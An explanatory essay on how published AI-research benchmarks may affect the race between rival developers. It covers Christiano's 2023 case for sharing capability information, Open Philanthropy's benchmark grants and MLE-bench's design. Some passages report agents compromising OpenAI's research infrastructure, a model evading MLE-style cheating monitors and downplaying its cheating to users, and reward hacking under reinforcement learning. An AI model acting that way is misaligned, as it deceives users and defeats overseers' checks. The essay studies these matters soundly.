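# AI research benchmarks as shared targets for rival developers

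## How a public test could bring rival AI developers level

AI research benchmarks are standard tests of how well AI systems do the work of building other AI systems, such as writing training code, running experiments and reproducing published results. The best known are MLE-bench, RE-Bench, PaperBench and the time-horizon measurements of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Their publishers wanted, among other things, early warning of when AI could improve AI with little human help. But because the tests are public, the companies that train the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, can also see what the tests reward and how their rivals score. Publication might therefore lead rival developers to automate AI research closer together in time than they otherwise would.

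### Benchmarks and agents

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) divides the classic kind into four parts: a learning problem, a dataset split into training and evaluation sets, a metric, and a public leaderboard. In MNIST, a well-known early example, the problem is to recognise handwritten digits and the metric is accuracy on the evaluation set. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) adds that a research community must also adopt the dataset and metric as a shared framework for comparing methods. Benchmarking spread through machine translation and speech recognition with sponsorship from DARPA, the US defence research agency, so competing teams have had common targets from early on.

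To test research ability, testers use an agent, which is a language model running in a loop with tools so that it can write a program, run it, read the output and try again over many steps. The software around the model, called a scaffold, supplies the tools, a memory and a strategy for searching among possible solutions. A tester gives the agent written instructions, data, some computing power and a time limit for a task, such as training an image classifier that beats a given accuracy. The agent works until it submits a result or runs out of time, and then a program or a human marker scores what it produced. Some testers also set the same tasks to human specialists so that they can compare the scores.

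Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that these scores vary with the scaffold, and that tasks drawn from public websites may already be in a model's training data (contamination). Top scores can also reach a test's ceiling quickly (saturation), after which the test no longer separates the best models. Real research has vaguer aims and messier feedback than any benchmark. They think a rising score can show that automation is getting closer, but might not show how far away it is.

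### What automated AI research means

Chan and colleagues divide AI research into four activities: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. They use "automation" for any use of AI in these activities, from suggesting hypotheses to replacing whole research teams. The rivalry between developers depends on a stronger condition, in which AI systems do most of the work of improving AI and need little human labour. A developer reaches the threshold when its AI can do this.

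A developer can use agents heavily and still fall short of the threshold. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. The company also said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI hopes to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028.

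Others draw the line by how much AI speeds up research. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a self-described rough research note, sets a danger threshold at AI that could make a developer's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. Its author thinks this would probably require automating more than 75% of AI research tasks. Chan and colleagues find that existing benchmarks deal mainly with software engineering and much less with generating and ranking ideas, so a developer's AI could score very well on them and still be some distance from the threshold.

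### Arriving sooner and arriving together

The hypothesis is that publishing tests of AI research ability shortens the time between the first and second developers reaching the threshold, compared with nobody publishing them. This could be false even if the tests speed up every developer.

A published test can have two distinct effects. The speed effect is how much sooner one developer reaches the threshold because of the test. The gap effect is how much the test changes the time between the first and second developers reaching it. If the leader is 12 months from the threshold and the follower is 18, the gap is six months.

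| Effect of the published test | Leader arrives | Follower arrives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | Month 12 | Month 18 | 6 months |
| Saves each developer 3 months | Month 9 | Month 15 | 6 months |
| Saves the leader 1 month, the follower 4 | Month 11 | Month 14 | 3 months |
| Saves the leader 4 months, the follower 1 | Month 8 | Month 17 | 9 months |

A public test narrows the gap between two developers by the time it saves the follower minus the time it saves the leader. If it saves each of them three months, automated research arrives three months sooner and the gap stays the same. If it saves the leader one month and the follower four, automated research arrives only one month sooner, but a six-month gap shrinks to three. Someone who fears that automated research will come too soon should prefer the second test, and someone who fears a close race should prefer the first.

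In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treats faster development and a closer race as separate effects of sharing code and science. He expects a marginal increase in openness to affect speed modestly at most, and gives more weight to the closer race. His slides from the same year, *Interactions Between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*, list benchmarks among the things developers can be open about. He suggests there that the gap between the leader and the nearest follower would be a couple of years under low openness, a few months under high openness, and zero in the limit. The first two figures have question marks in the slides and are best read as guesses.

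Debate about benchmarks has mostly concerned the speed of AI development. In *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Charlie_Guthmann (2026) weighs faster development against better forecasting and knowing when to raise the alarm. One reply mentions a race dynamic, with clear targets and competition for the top place, but nobody in the thread discusses who gains more from the targets.

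### Four ways publication could act

A published test draws developers' attention to a capability and suggests that it is worth having. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) says that benchmarks steer progress as well as measure it. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI systems may remain unable to keep learning over long periods partly because no strong benchmark for this ability exists. A developer already aiming to automate research learns little from a test of that capability, while one that had not thought of it may move people and computing power to it. The test should therefore mainly help developers that are behind, especially those furthest behind.

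The leading companies probably don't need a public benchmark to point them towards automating AI research. Chan and colleagues cite Sam Altman of OpenAI, who expects an automated AI researcher by 2028, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in 2025 that one was a few years away. The opening post of the LessWrong forum thread *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain* argues that a benchmark is valuable to anyone building an AI to do AI research, because it shows where to improve. A reply suggests that the large companies already have internal benchmarks, so publishing one informs the public without giving those companies much advantage. Followers' internal tests or hiring plans could settle the matter, because any that predate the public benchmarks would show that publication did not give those followers their goal.

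Publishing a benchmark also gives developers tasks to train on. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. This requires tasks that can be scored reliably, which a benchmark provides. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes tasks with checkable answers as natural targets for this kind of training. Specialists need time to write such tasks for AI research. A leading developer has probably done this work already, and a follower can use the published tasks instead of writing its own. The follower still needs the computing power to train on them, so publication mostly helps well-funded companies that are short of good tasks.

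A public benchmark may do little to help a follower catch up, because it may cover only a small part of the work it stands for. Developers who want to train agents would have to build or buy many more tasks, and if these private collections are far larger than the public ones, the public ones probably explain little of any narrowing in the gap. A held-out set, meaning test tasks that the publisher keeps private, can help show whether a follower has made real progress. If its scores rise on the public tasks but stay flat on private tasks of the same kind, it has learned the test and come no closer to the threshold. Public tasks are also less useful where success is hard to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations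 and its staff considered none of the results useful. Training on public tasks could therefore bring a follower level in coding but leave it well behind in research judgement.

A shared benchmark shows developers where their rivals stand, though probably not equally well. Chan and colleagues expect organisations with strong results to publish them for marketing and recruitment, while weak results may go unreported or be reported selectively. A follower would then see the leader's position more clearly than the leader sees the follower's. Knowing that a result is possible, and roughly how far away it is, can justify a change of plan. Benchmark scores would matter more as research becomes automated. According to Forethought's note, a developer can currently rule out very rapid progress at a rival by checking roughly how much computing power the rival has. That inference would no longer hold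 if software alone could produce fast progress, and scores on a shared test might partly replace it.

A company that learns it is behind may work to stay competitive or give up. Lemus and Marshall (2021), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, note that theory allows either response among contestants who can see a leaderboard. Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha (2019) studied innovation contests with a fixed end date and found that, in their model, a public leaderboard lowers both effort and the quality of the innovations. Their laboratory experiment largely supported this. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015), in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, studied the effect of extra rivals rather than leaderboards, using 2,775 contestants whom the organisers had assigned at random to 755 software contests. Most contestants performed worse when they faced more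 competition, but the most skilled performed better.

If AI developers behave like those contestants, visible scores might push the few companies near the front to try harder and discourage the rest. The gap between first and second would then narrow, while some companies further behind dropped out. The comparison is loose, since the race to automated research has no fixed end date and a company can profit from coming second. The idea would lose support if followers did not change their spending or research plans after a rival published a high score, or if the leader reacted more strongly than they did. Better information could also calm a race. *Information Hazards in AI Races* argues that a competitor that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability and so raise the risk. A leader that can see it is well ahead has more reason to use some of that lead to work on safety.

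The remaining way a public test could bring developers level is by attracting attention and investment. *Reality Check* (2025) holds that benchmarks shape perceptions of progress and inform investment cycles. METR's chart of rising time horizons has had an unusually wide audience: Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople repeatedly posting it on X. If a chart persuades investors that AI research is close to automation, developers should find it easier to raise money for computing power. It is hard to say which developer this favours. A follower short of funds may gain more from each extra dollar, but investors may simply back whichever developer ranks first.

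Of the four routes, this one is the most likely to widen the gap. Funding records could show whether it does, since new money going mostly to the top scorer would count against convergence. Benchmarks may also move very little money. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion, the commenter MichaelDickens doubts that people with real power pay attention to benchmarks in the way that matters, and guesses that politicians respond more to obvious abilities, such as a model that writes good code. Investors may also respond more to such abilities than to benchmarks.

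### Convergence without any tests

Rival developers might draw level even if nobody had ever published a test. They buy chips from a small group of suppliers, so a wait for the next generation of chips delays them all. They also hire from one another, and Bostrom named the movement of staff and interns as an important way for ideas to spread. He argued that if everyone has the same algorithms, the main differences left are in computing power and data. The large companies published most of their research when he was writing, but they now guard more of it. For example, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared with much of its evidence redacted because, in Anthropic's words, it "could accelerate other AI developers". This secrecy slows the spread of methods but does little to stop people from changing jobs.

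Shared customers may matter as much as a shared benchmark. A company choosing an AI coding tool can compare several suppliers and ask each for whatever the others offer. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's Codex, Google's Antigravity and Anthropic's Claude Code all automate software engineering, which is a large part of AI research. Commercial demand would have pushed these three developers in the same direction even without a benchmark.

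Benchmarks may also make developers' methods more similar. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports an argument by Koch and Peterson that when prestige depends on top scores, the safest choice is to improve proven methods step by step. If developers all do this, they will differ less in their ideas and more in how much computing power they can afford. This favors a rich developer trying to catch up over a poor one with an original approach.

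If shared chips, staff, methods and customers are enough to explain convergence, developers should converge at about the same rate in abilities with and without a public test, and that rate should not change when a test is published. If published tests matter, the gap should close faster in the tested abilities after publication. Real data will not separate the two explanations cleanly. Researchers tend to write tests for abilities that are already improving, and two developers with near-maximum scores on a test look equal even if their abilities differ widely. The causes can also work together, since a clear target is of little use to a trailing developer that cannot get the chips to pursue it.

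### Why a near-tie matters

Bostrom's chief worry about a close race is that it removes the option of pausing. He imagines that making an advanced system controllable takes six months after the rest of the system is finished. A leader six months ahead could just about do that work before the follower caught up, but a leader three months ahead would finish it three months after the follower had caught up, and the follower might have skipped the work altogether. Safety measures that reduce performance raise the same difficulty. A developer whose safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one can accept that slowdown only if it has a large lead. The follower is no freer to be cautious, because every month it spends on caution leaves it further behind.

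Developers may be able to pause briefly even in a tight race. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, after it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. A developer with a three-month lead could easily pause for two weeks and stay ahead, but a six-month pause would outlast its lead.

Once AI begins to speed up research, however, a gap measured in months can be misleading. At Forethought's threshold, a developer that used to halve the computing power needed for training every 12 months would do so every four months. Three months at that pace would bring as much software progress as nine months did before. A follower three months behind could therefore be far behind in capability, and the leader would be widening its lead because it crossed the threshold first. Forethought warns in its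 note that developers in this position may come to believe they must "rush or fall behind".

A close race may also be desirable. Bostrom argues that tighter competition makes it less likely that one developer becomes powerful enough to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI, and he cites this as one of the stated motives for founding OpenAI. Forethought's author similarly fears that a single company controlling an AI workforce with the output of millions of top experts could gain power illegitimately. A published test that narrowed the gap between developers would reduce this danger, but narrowing the gap would also make a pause harder.

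The risk also does not have to rise steadily as the gap closes. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *International Races for Risky Technologies*, model states that must decide whether to deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is weak, the lagging state leaves the risky technology alone until it catches up. If they are very hostile and the lagging state is close behind, it cuts corners on safety to gamble for an advantage, and the shared risk falls if it catches up completely. The model covers states, but if the result also applies to companies, a published test would be most dangerous if it brought a hostile follower from far behind to just behind.

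## The 2023 decision to fund and publish tests of AI agents

Many of the first public tests of AI agents came from people who feared advanced AI. In 2023 some of them debated whether publishing such tests would do more harm than good. Their main worry was that good information about agents could attract investment or show researchers what to fix, and so bring dangerous AI sooner. They decided the benefits were larger, but said very little about which developers would gain most.

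### Christiano's argument for sharing

The fullest case for publication is Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team, ARC Evals, later became METR. He wrote the post in July 2023 at the team's request, while encouraging it to share more of its tasks and test methods, the results of particular agents, and accounts of what those agents did well and badly. He also favored publishing small improvements in agent design where these were hard to separate from the results. On 1 August the team described some of its tests of GPT-4 and Claude but left out the transcripts and the details of its agents. Christiano thought it should eventually be much more open.

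He guessed that a realistic improvement in public understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent. A developer that underestimates its own model may spend too little on security or wrongly assume that the model cannot tell a test from real use. He thought governments would respond mainly to evidence of dangerous abilities, unless a serious accident came first.

He expected a smaller downside because people who never use language models would learn much more from a published result than people who work with them every day. The latter already have a good feel for what the models can do, so the researchers and companies doing most to speed up AI would react least. Many of them were also already working as hard as they could and running short of chips and trained scientists, so extra enthusiasm would have less and less effect.

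Christiano also doubted that developers needed outsiders to show them new methods. Within two months of GPT-3's release in 2020, several people had independently discovered chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning step by step. OpenAI's staff had discussed the idea before they trained GPT-3.

### Paying back the lost time

Publication would still speed up progress somewhat, but Christiano expected slower progress later to offset part of this. In 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they were spending only millions on turning those models into agents, developers would leave cheap improvements to agents unmade until the incentive grew, then make them all in a rush. He called this an overhang. Making the improvements early would leave fewer for later. He guessed that for each day of progress gained through better agents, half a day would be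 lost later, and he thought any figure from zero to 0.9 days was reasonable.

The value of this trade depends on how much more useful a later day is. Christiano thought that a day of technical safety work would be worth about twice as much once AI systems were very powerful, and in many cases more, because researchers could then study the systems that worried them. The net value of the trade, in present days, is *rm* − 1, where *r* is the number of days returned for each day lost and *m* is the value of a later day relative to a present one.

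| Days returned for each day lost | Later day worth the same | Later day worth twice as much | Later day worth three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +1.7 |

If each day given up returns half a day later, and later days are worth twice as much, the trade breaks even. For policy work, Christiano believed later days were worth more than that, which would make the trade a net gain. He thought one extra day for policy in 2023 was worth far more than two a few years earlier, and he expected the value to double several more times.

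The half-day offset was a guess about a neglected field. Christiano pointed out in a footnote that speeding up all AI progress by a day brings powerful AI a day closer, so the average offset across all kinds of progress must be zero. The offset is positive for fields with little investment and negative for fields with a lot. Agents were a minor field in 2023 and are now among the leading developers' main products, so half a day is probably too high for a test published today.

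His "wild guess" was that the total benefits of sharing were five to ten times the harm from acceleration. This estimate did not depend on his view that agents were an unusually safe kind of AI. He also thought a small group should not act alone against the consensus about risk. He believed most AI safety researchers supported sharing, and said he would become more sceptical if he learned that most people in a relevant community opposed it.

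### Open Philanthropy's call for benchmarks

Ajeya Cotra was then preparing to fund tests of this kind at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving. In November 2023 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for benchmarks of agents on "consequential real-world tasks", with grants of about $0.3 million to $3 million each. It wanted to know when agents might replace people in large professions, cause destruction on a huge scale, or greatly speed up research, especially AI research.

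Existing tests could not settle such questions. Open Philanthropy gave the example of a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the most worried third of participants put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 7.5%, and the least worried third put it at 0.01%. Yet both groups expected the same top scores by 2030 on two well-known benchmarks, about 87% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and 89% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so neither score could show which group was right about the danger.

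A follow-up project found that the two groups did disagree about whether ARC Evals or a similar project would conclude by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The worried group put the chance at 28.3% and the sceptics put it at 1%. The sceptics said such a finding would make them more concerned.

The funder therefore wanted tasks from real professions, the hardest of which would take a human specialist a few hours or more, and scores that rose gradually as agents improved. It suggested giving partial credit for unfinished work. These qualities make a test a better warning, but also more useful to a developer, because engineers can use finely graded scores on realistic tasks to tell whether each change to an agent has helped.

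Open Philanthropy acknowledged that benchmarks might speed up dangerous AI but judged that the benefits were greater. It refused to fund projects mainly aimed at improving agents, but accepted that grantees might improve them a little while collecting their first results. At a webinar for applicants, its staff suggested that in some cases a team could reduce the risk by not releasing its benchmark. The programme closed in July 2024 after awarding $25 million. Open Philanthropy's *Matthew Kenney Language Model Capabilities Benchmarking* describes one of the awards, $397,350 for measuring how well agents could accelerate AI research.

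Some of the money went to people who also built agents. *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected to two awards. Princeton University received $1,045,620 for a software engineering benchmark led by Karthik Narasimhan, whose stated goal was to build intelligent agents. Carnegie Mellon University received $547,452 for a benchmark of office and software work led by Graham Neubig, a co-founder of the company behind OpenDevin, an open-source coding agent. If these grants helped their recipients build agents, they helped groups outside the leading companies, and anyone could use OpenDevin.

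A commenter named Owen replied that without a new benchmark, people would probably aim at another one about as good, whereas the public would gain something new to help it understand AI. But the funder had launched the programme because almost no existing benchmark measured these abilities. Developers with good private tests could aim at those instead, but others may have had no substitute.

Open Philanthropy also ran a parallel call for evidence other than benchmarks, such as surveys and randomised trials. Cotra later told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that this call drew much less interest because good measures of this kind are harder to think of. A trial of how much AI speeds up programmers can inform the public without giving developers a set of tasks to work on. The two calls were therefore likely to produce more targets for developers than their designers had planned.

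### Cotra's survey

In September 2023, before launching the calls, Cotra sent her plans to 47 other specialists with a one-page account of the risks and benefits, and asked whether she should go ahead. She told them she expected the work to shorten the time until superhuman AI, but thought the benefits outweighed this harm. She asked because she was worried about the unilateralist's curse, which is that when many people could each take a risky step alone, the most optimistic is likely to take it, even if most of the others think it harmful.

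Setting aside whether the money could be better spent, 11 of the 30 respondents called the plan positive and 14 leaned positive. Four had no idea, one leaned negative, and nobody chose "negative". Their first instincts were less favourable. Sixteen liked the idea and 11 felt torn. Twenty-five rated the independence of their views at four or five out of five.

The choice of people to survey matters more than the missing replies. Even if all 17 who didn't answer had opposed the idea, 25 of the 47 would still have supported it. But Cotra had chosen relatively senior people who had worked full-time for several years on reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe and had probably thought about this question already. She tried to include academics, policy specialists, employees of AI companies and people close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for its pessimism about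 AI. The survey is good evidence that most established people in this field did not want to stop her, which was what she needed to know. It is weaker evidence that they were right, since many of them worked with one another and had read the same arguments.

Some respondents also had a close interest in the outcome. One was Christiano, who is married to Cotra. She barred ARC Evals from applying because of the marriage. Another was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Bostrom also responded. Six years earlier, he had treated faster development and a closer race as separate effects of openness, but his answer is not public. Cotra asked respondents only to judge the plan as a whole, so the totals do not show whether any of them had considered how it would affect the gap between developers.

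Nate Soares of MIRI was one of the four who had no idea. He thought there was a good chance that tests would miss the real problems and create a false sense of security. He also thought that even an accurate warning might be useless, because nobody had a workable plan for responding to it. He wanted the effort to go into hard limits on AI capabilities. He could imagine tests helping to enforce such limits, but did not expect people to use them that way. If nobody acts on a warning, the benefit in Christiano's ratio is close to zero, and even a small acceleration outweighs it.

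Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, leaned in favor, depending on how much cutting-edge work on agents the money would pay for. He thought it would be bad to spend $5 million training advanced language models on a wide range of game environments, but that projects costing less than $1 million were probably good on balance. He was more confident than Cotra that slowing AI down was desirable.

### Steiner's objection

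Charlie Steiner, an AI alignment researcher, later raised a narrower objection on LessWrong, in the thread about why anyone counts capability benchmarks as safety work. He could see the point of testing whether a model helps to make biological weapons, since an AI company has its own reasons to remove that ability. Tests of machine learning and software engineering puzzled him, because companies want those abilities. He had little use for machine learning scores in his own work and could not see what a legislator would do with them, but he thought they were clearly useful to anyone building an AI to do AI research.

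One reply was that anyone who wants to restrict AI has to say when the restriction begins, and a test score can set that threshold. Politicians who doubt that AI will matter much may also accept a rule that takes effect only if a model reaches a certain score. This reply answers Steiner only if governments or companies act on the scores. Another participant doubted that politicians could predict which results would change their minds, and thought many tests were really meant to persuade people in the technology industry.

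Later experience gave some support to these doubts. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, argued that no scientific result could replace advocacy, and that results needed to come with recommendations and enforcement. Jim Babcock replied that tests also help experts keep track of AI. The funder, Open Philanthropy, still believed in thresholds. When it opened a new funding call in February 2025, it argued that rules based on capabilities need accurate tests, and worried that existing methods were not mature enough to support such rules.

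In other replies to Steiner, one participant suggested that the big companies already had private benchmarks. Another argued that a lack of benchmarks wasn't holding developers back, so one more was "extremely unlikely" to make a significant difference to progress. Both replies are plausible for the leading companies, but neither included evidence about less advanced developers.

In another reply, a benchmark's power to persuade looked like a drawback. Many people in the technology industry dismissed AI as a fad, and an impressive result might convince them that the danger was real. But the writer noted that the same result would help developers win over doubters who might then fund them.

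### How the predictions held up

Christiano expected agents to be safer than other powerful AI. The kind he described breaks a job into steps that a person can understand and uses a language model to carry out each one roughly as a person would. Nobody has to define success as a number, so there should be less reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. He thought agents might become as useful as people before reward hacking became serious.

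Habryka disagreed in a comment on the post. He expected developers to build agents mainly by training them end to end with reinforcement learning in complicated environments, which would make the agents hard to inspect and control. Christiano guessed that such training would make "at most marginal differences" to how well agents worked.

Habryka's forecast was the better one. Developers began to train models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and the models' results improved sharply. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* (2024) argued that once training rewards only the final result, people can no longer trust a model's written reasoning to reflect how it reached its answer. Its author had earlier thought language models might be a safe route to human-level AI. Serious trouble also came before agents could do a researcher's whole job, when OpenAI's research infrastructure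 was compromised in 2026.

Christiano was right about some of the details. He had predicted that models trained this way would still write readable reasoning, divide their work into steps and use human tools, and today's agents generally do. In the same discussion, he said that his case did not depend on agents being safe, because the value of public understanding was enough on its own. In theory, then, his ratio of five to ten still holds despite the mistake. The larger problem is that his estimate did not account for developers using reinforcement learning to train on tasks like the published ones.

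The predicted slowdown is harder to check. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* (2026) reports that the length of task agents can complete had been doubling about every seven months, but doubled about every three and a half months for more recent models. A broader index of AI capabilities also began rising about twice as fast in early 2024. Faster progress does not refute Christiano, who predicted only that progress would be slower than it would have been without the early investment, a comparison nobody can observe. But the trend does not support his guess either, and it is a reason to prefer the lower end of his range.

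Tests of agents also became obsolete sooner than their funder expected. Cotra had thought the benchmarks from her call would last two to three years, with agents reaching the top scores in 2026. About a year after the first grants, comparable tests seemed likely to last only 12 to 18 months. After joining METR, she reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that her January forecasts for software engineering already looked much too cautious. It is unclear whether publication contributed to this speed, but a test that saturates in half the expected time gives the public about half as many months of useful information, which lowers the benefit in Christiano's ratio.

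Cotra now expects benchmarks to be less useful as a warning. She told 80,000 Hours that benchmarks alone would not lead anyone to sound the alarm, because models reach top scores on each generation of benchmarks, but the tests are too easy for those scores to show that a model is dangerous. She would rather companies report whether AI is helping them make discoveries faster.

### Rivals' relative positions

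Christiano mostly treated developers as a single group that might move faster or slower, but his reasons for expecting little acceleration suggest that publishing tests would help followers more than the leader. If people who already know more learn less from a test, a developer that is behind on agents should learn more from it than the leader.

If he is right about repayment, the effect on the gap would also be smaller. Suppose that a published test at first saves the leader one month and the follower four, so that a six-month gap shrinks to three. If each then loses half of what it gained, the leader ends up half a month early and the follower two months early, and the gap is four and a half months. But if the slowdown comes only after both developers have crossed the threshold, they still cross it three months apart.

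Counting the harm from a closer race might not reverse Christiano's conclusion. If he is right that the benefits of sharing are five to ten times the harm from acceleration, a closer race would have to do four to nine times as much harm as the acceleration to cancel them. But the ratio could easily be two if governments ignore the results, and then a closer race would only have to do as much harm as the acceleration.

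A few people raised the question of rivalry in 2023. One commenter under Christiano's post feared that companies would compete for the best result on ARC Evals' tests to prove that they had the most capable model. The commenter suggested publishing only the best performance on each task, without the results of individual models, so that the public would know what AI could do but companies would not learn how they ranked. The team replied that its August publication gave only the number of agents that had completed each task, which had a similar effect. Later benchmarks generally lacked this protection because their published results included a score for each named model.

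Companies do not seem to think that these scores reveal much to rivals. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that they do not treat benchmark results as sensitive, but they try to hide how quickly they are finding better algorithms. Rivals would be eager to copy a company that seemed to be finding them very fast. This secrecy suggests that the leaders see their methods as the real source of their advantage. Their openness about scores is only indirect evidence that the tests do little to help rivals, because a company may publish a high score to win customers even if it also helps a competitor.

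METR now makes a similar distinction between tests and developers' secrets. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing and what it can do, and they refer to it by a codename. This policy keeps a leading developer's unreleased results from its rivals. METR eventually publishes much of its own work, including methods and tasks, and any developer can use the tasks once they are public.

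## MLE-bench and PaperBench

The 2023 debate was mainly about tests that nonprofits and universities would build, but two of the best-known tests came from a developer, OpenAI. It published MLE-bench, which tests machine learning engineering, in October 2024, and PaperBench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, in April 2025. Anyone could download the code for both, including OpenAI's rivals.

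### Competing for Kaggle medals

Kaggle is a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a given dataset. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turned 75 of its past competitions into tasks for agents. In one, the agent predicts how quickly mRNA vaccines degrade, and another is part of an effort to read ancient scrolls.

The team started with 5,673 completed competitions, dropped those that Kaggle users had organised, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. It kept 75 that resembled modern engineering work and that it could grade reliably. It estimated that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution to 22 of them in under two hours, not counting the time it takes to train the models. Another 38 would take two to ten hours, and 15 would take longer.

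For each competition, an agent receives the original description and the data, trains a model, and submits a file of predictions. A grading program then compares the agent's score with those of the people who entered the real competition. Kaggle often keeps the answers to its test data secret, so MLE-bench usually sets aside a tenth of the published training data as a new test set.

An agent earns a medal if its score would have earned one on Kaggle. In a competition with 2,000 teams, the top 14 earn gold, the rest of the top 100 earn silver and the rest of the top 200 earn bronze. In a competition with fewer than 100 teams, the top 40% earn at least bronze. The main result is the percentage of attempts that earn any medal. Only nine people had ever won medals in 75 competitions, the number needed for full marks.

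Medals make very different competitions comparable, but an agent can miss a medal by a tiny difference in score. *MLE-World* (2026) cites a competition to spot cacti in aerial photographs in which 150 human teams scored a perfect 1.0, so an agent that scores 0.99996 gets no medal. The paper also compares two search strategies on 17 competitions and finds that the one with twice as many gold medals had the lower average rank. A small lead in medals is therefore weak evidence that one agent is better than another.

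Agents have 24 hours and a computer with one graphics chip (GPU) for each competition, while human competitors often have weeks or months. Even with the 24-hour limit, one run through all 75 competitions can take 1,800 hours of GPU time, and OpenAI recommends at least three runs because agents' results vary so much.

### What the first agents could do

OpenAI's team first tested GPT-4o with three scaffolds. It won medals in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, a scaffold designed for Kaggle competitions. With two general-purpose scaffolds, it won medals in 4.4% of attempts (OpenHands) and 0.8% (MLAB). OpenHands and MLAB often stopped early, sometimes within minutes, although their instructions were to use the full day. AIDE kept prompting the model to improve its solution until time ran out or it had written 500 versions.

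The team then ran other models with AIDE. OpenAI's o1-preview won medals in 16.9% of attempts, more than twice the 7.6% of its closest competitor from another company, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Meta's Llama 3.1 won medals in 3.0%. The choice of scaffold made a larger relative difference, since GPT-4o scored about 11 times as high with AIDE as with MLAB.

More attempts also helped. With eight tries at each competition, o1-preview won at least one medal in 34.1% of them. To estimate such figures, the team took all *n* recorded attempts at a competition, of which *c* had earned medals, and calculated the chance that *k* attempts drawn at random would include at least one winner:

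1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. If one of four attempts earned a medal, the chance of a medal with two tries is 1 − 3/6, or 50%. The team averaged these chances over all the competitions.

GPT-4o scored 17.0% with six attempts, about the same as o1-preview with one. This calculation counts a success if any attempt wins a medal, but an agent that does not know the test scores may submit the wrong attempt. A developer with a weaker model therefore may not be able to match the leader just by running more attempts.

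Extra hardware made little difference to GPT-4o's score on MLE-bench, which was 9.1% with no GPU, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two. The researchers saw no sign that the model tried to use the second GPU. In real AI research, a shortage of chips can stop a developer that is behind from running the experiments it needs. MLE-bench hardly tested this disadvantage in 2024, so equal scores did not show that two developers were equally close to automating AI research.

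### Checks for cheating

Many winning solutions to these competitions are on the internet. The rules forbid agents from looking them up or writing predictions from memory instead of training a model. A program that uses GPT-4o checks each agent's logs for signs of rule-breaking. Another program, Dolos, compares the agent's code with the 50 leading public solutions to the same competition. If the code is more than 60% similar to one of them, the attempt is disqualified and a person reviews it. The team found no cheating or plagiarism in its first results.

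A model might also have learned the solutions in training. To test this, the team rewrote all 75 descriptions to make the competitions harder to recognise, and GPT-4o's score fell only from 8.5% to 8.4%. GPT-4o also did no better on competitions whose winning solutions were more familiar to it. However, an earlier model, GPT-4, could reproduce rows from one famous Kaggle dataset, and the team gave no assurance about later models.

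Later models do try to cheat on similar tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute built a test called ImpossibleMLEBench, in which models are told to aim for impossibly good scores on machine learning tasks. According to OpenAI's July 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol, the institute found that the model sometimes took more sophisticated steps than its predecessor to avoid the checks it expected. It often played down its cheating in messages to the user while describing the same behaviour as cheating in its private reasoning. A high score from a recent model therefore needs closer checking than one from 2024.

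### Reproducing research papers

Kaggle competitions come with tidy data and one number to improve, both of which real AI research often lacks. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to such research. It has agents reproduce 20 papers that received special recognition at ICML 2024, a leading machine learning conference. The agent receives a paper and some clarifications from its authors, and must write all the code for the experiments from scratch.

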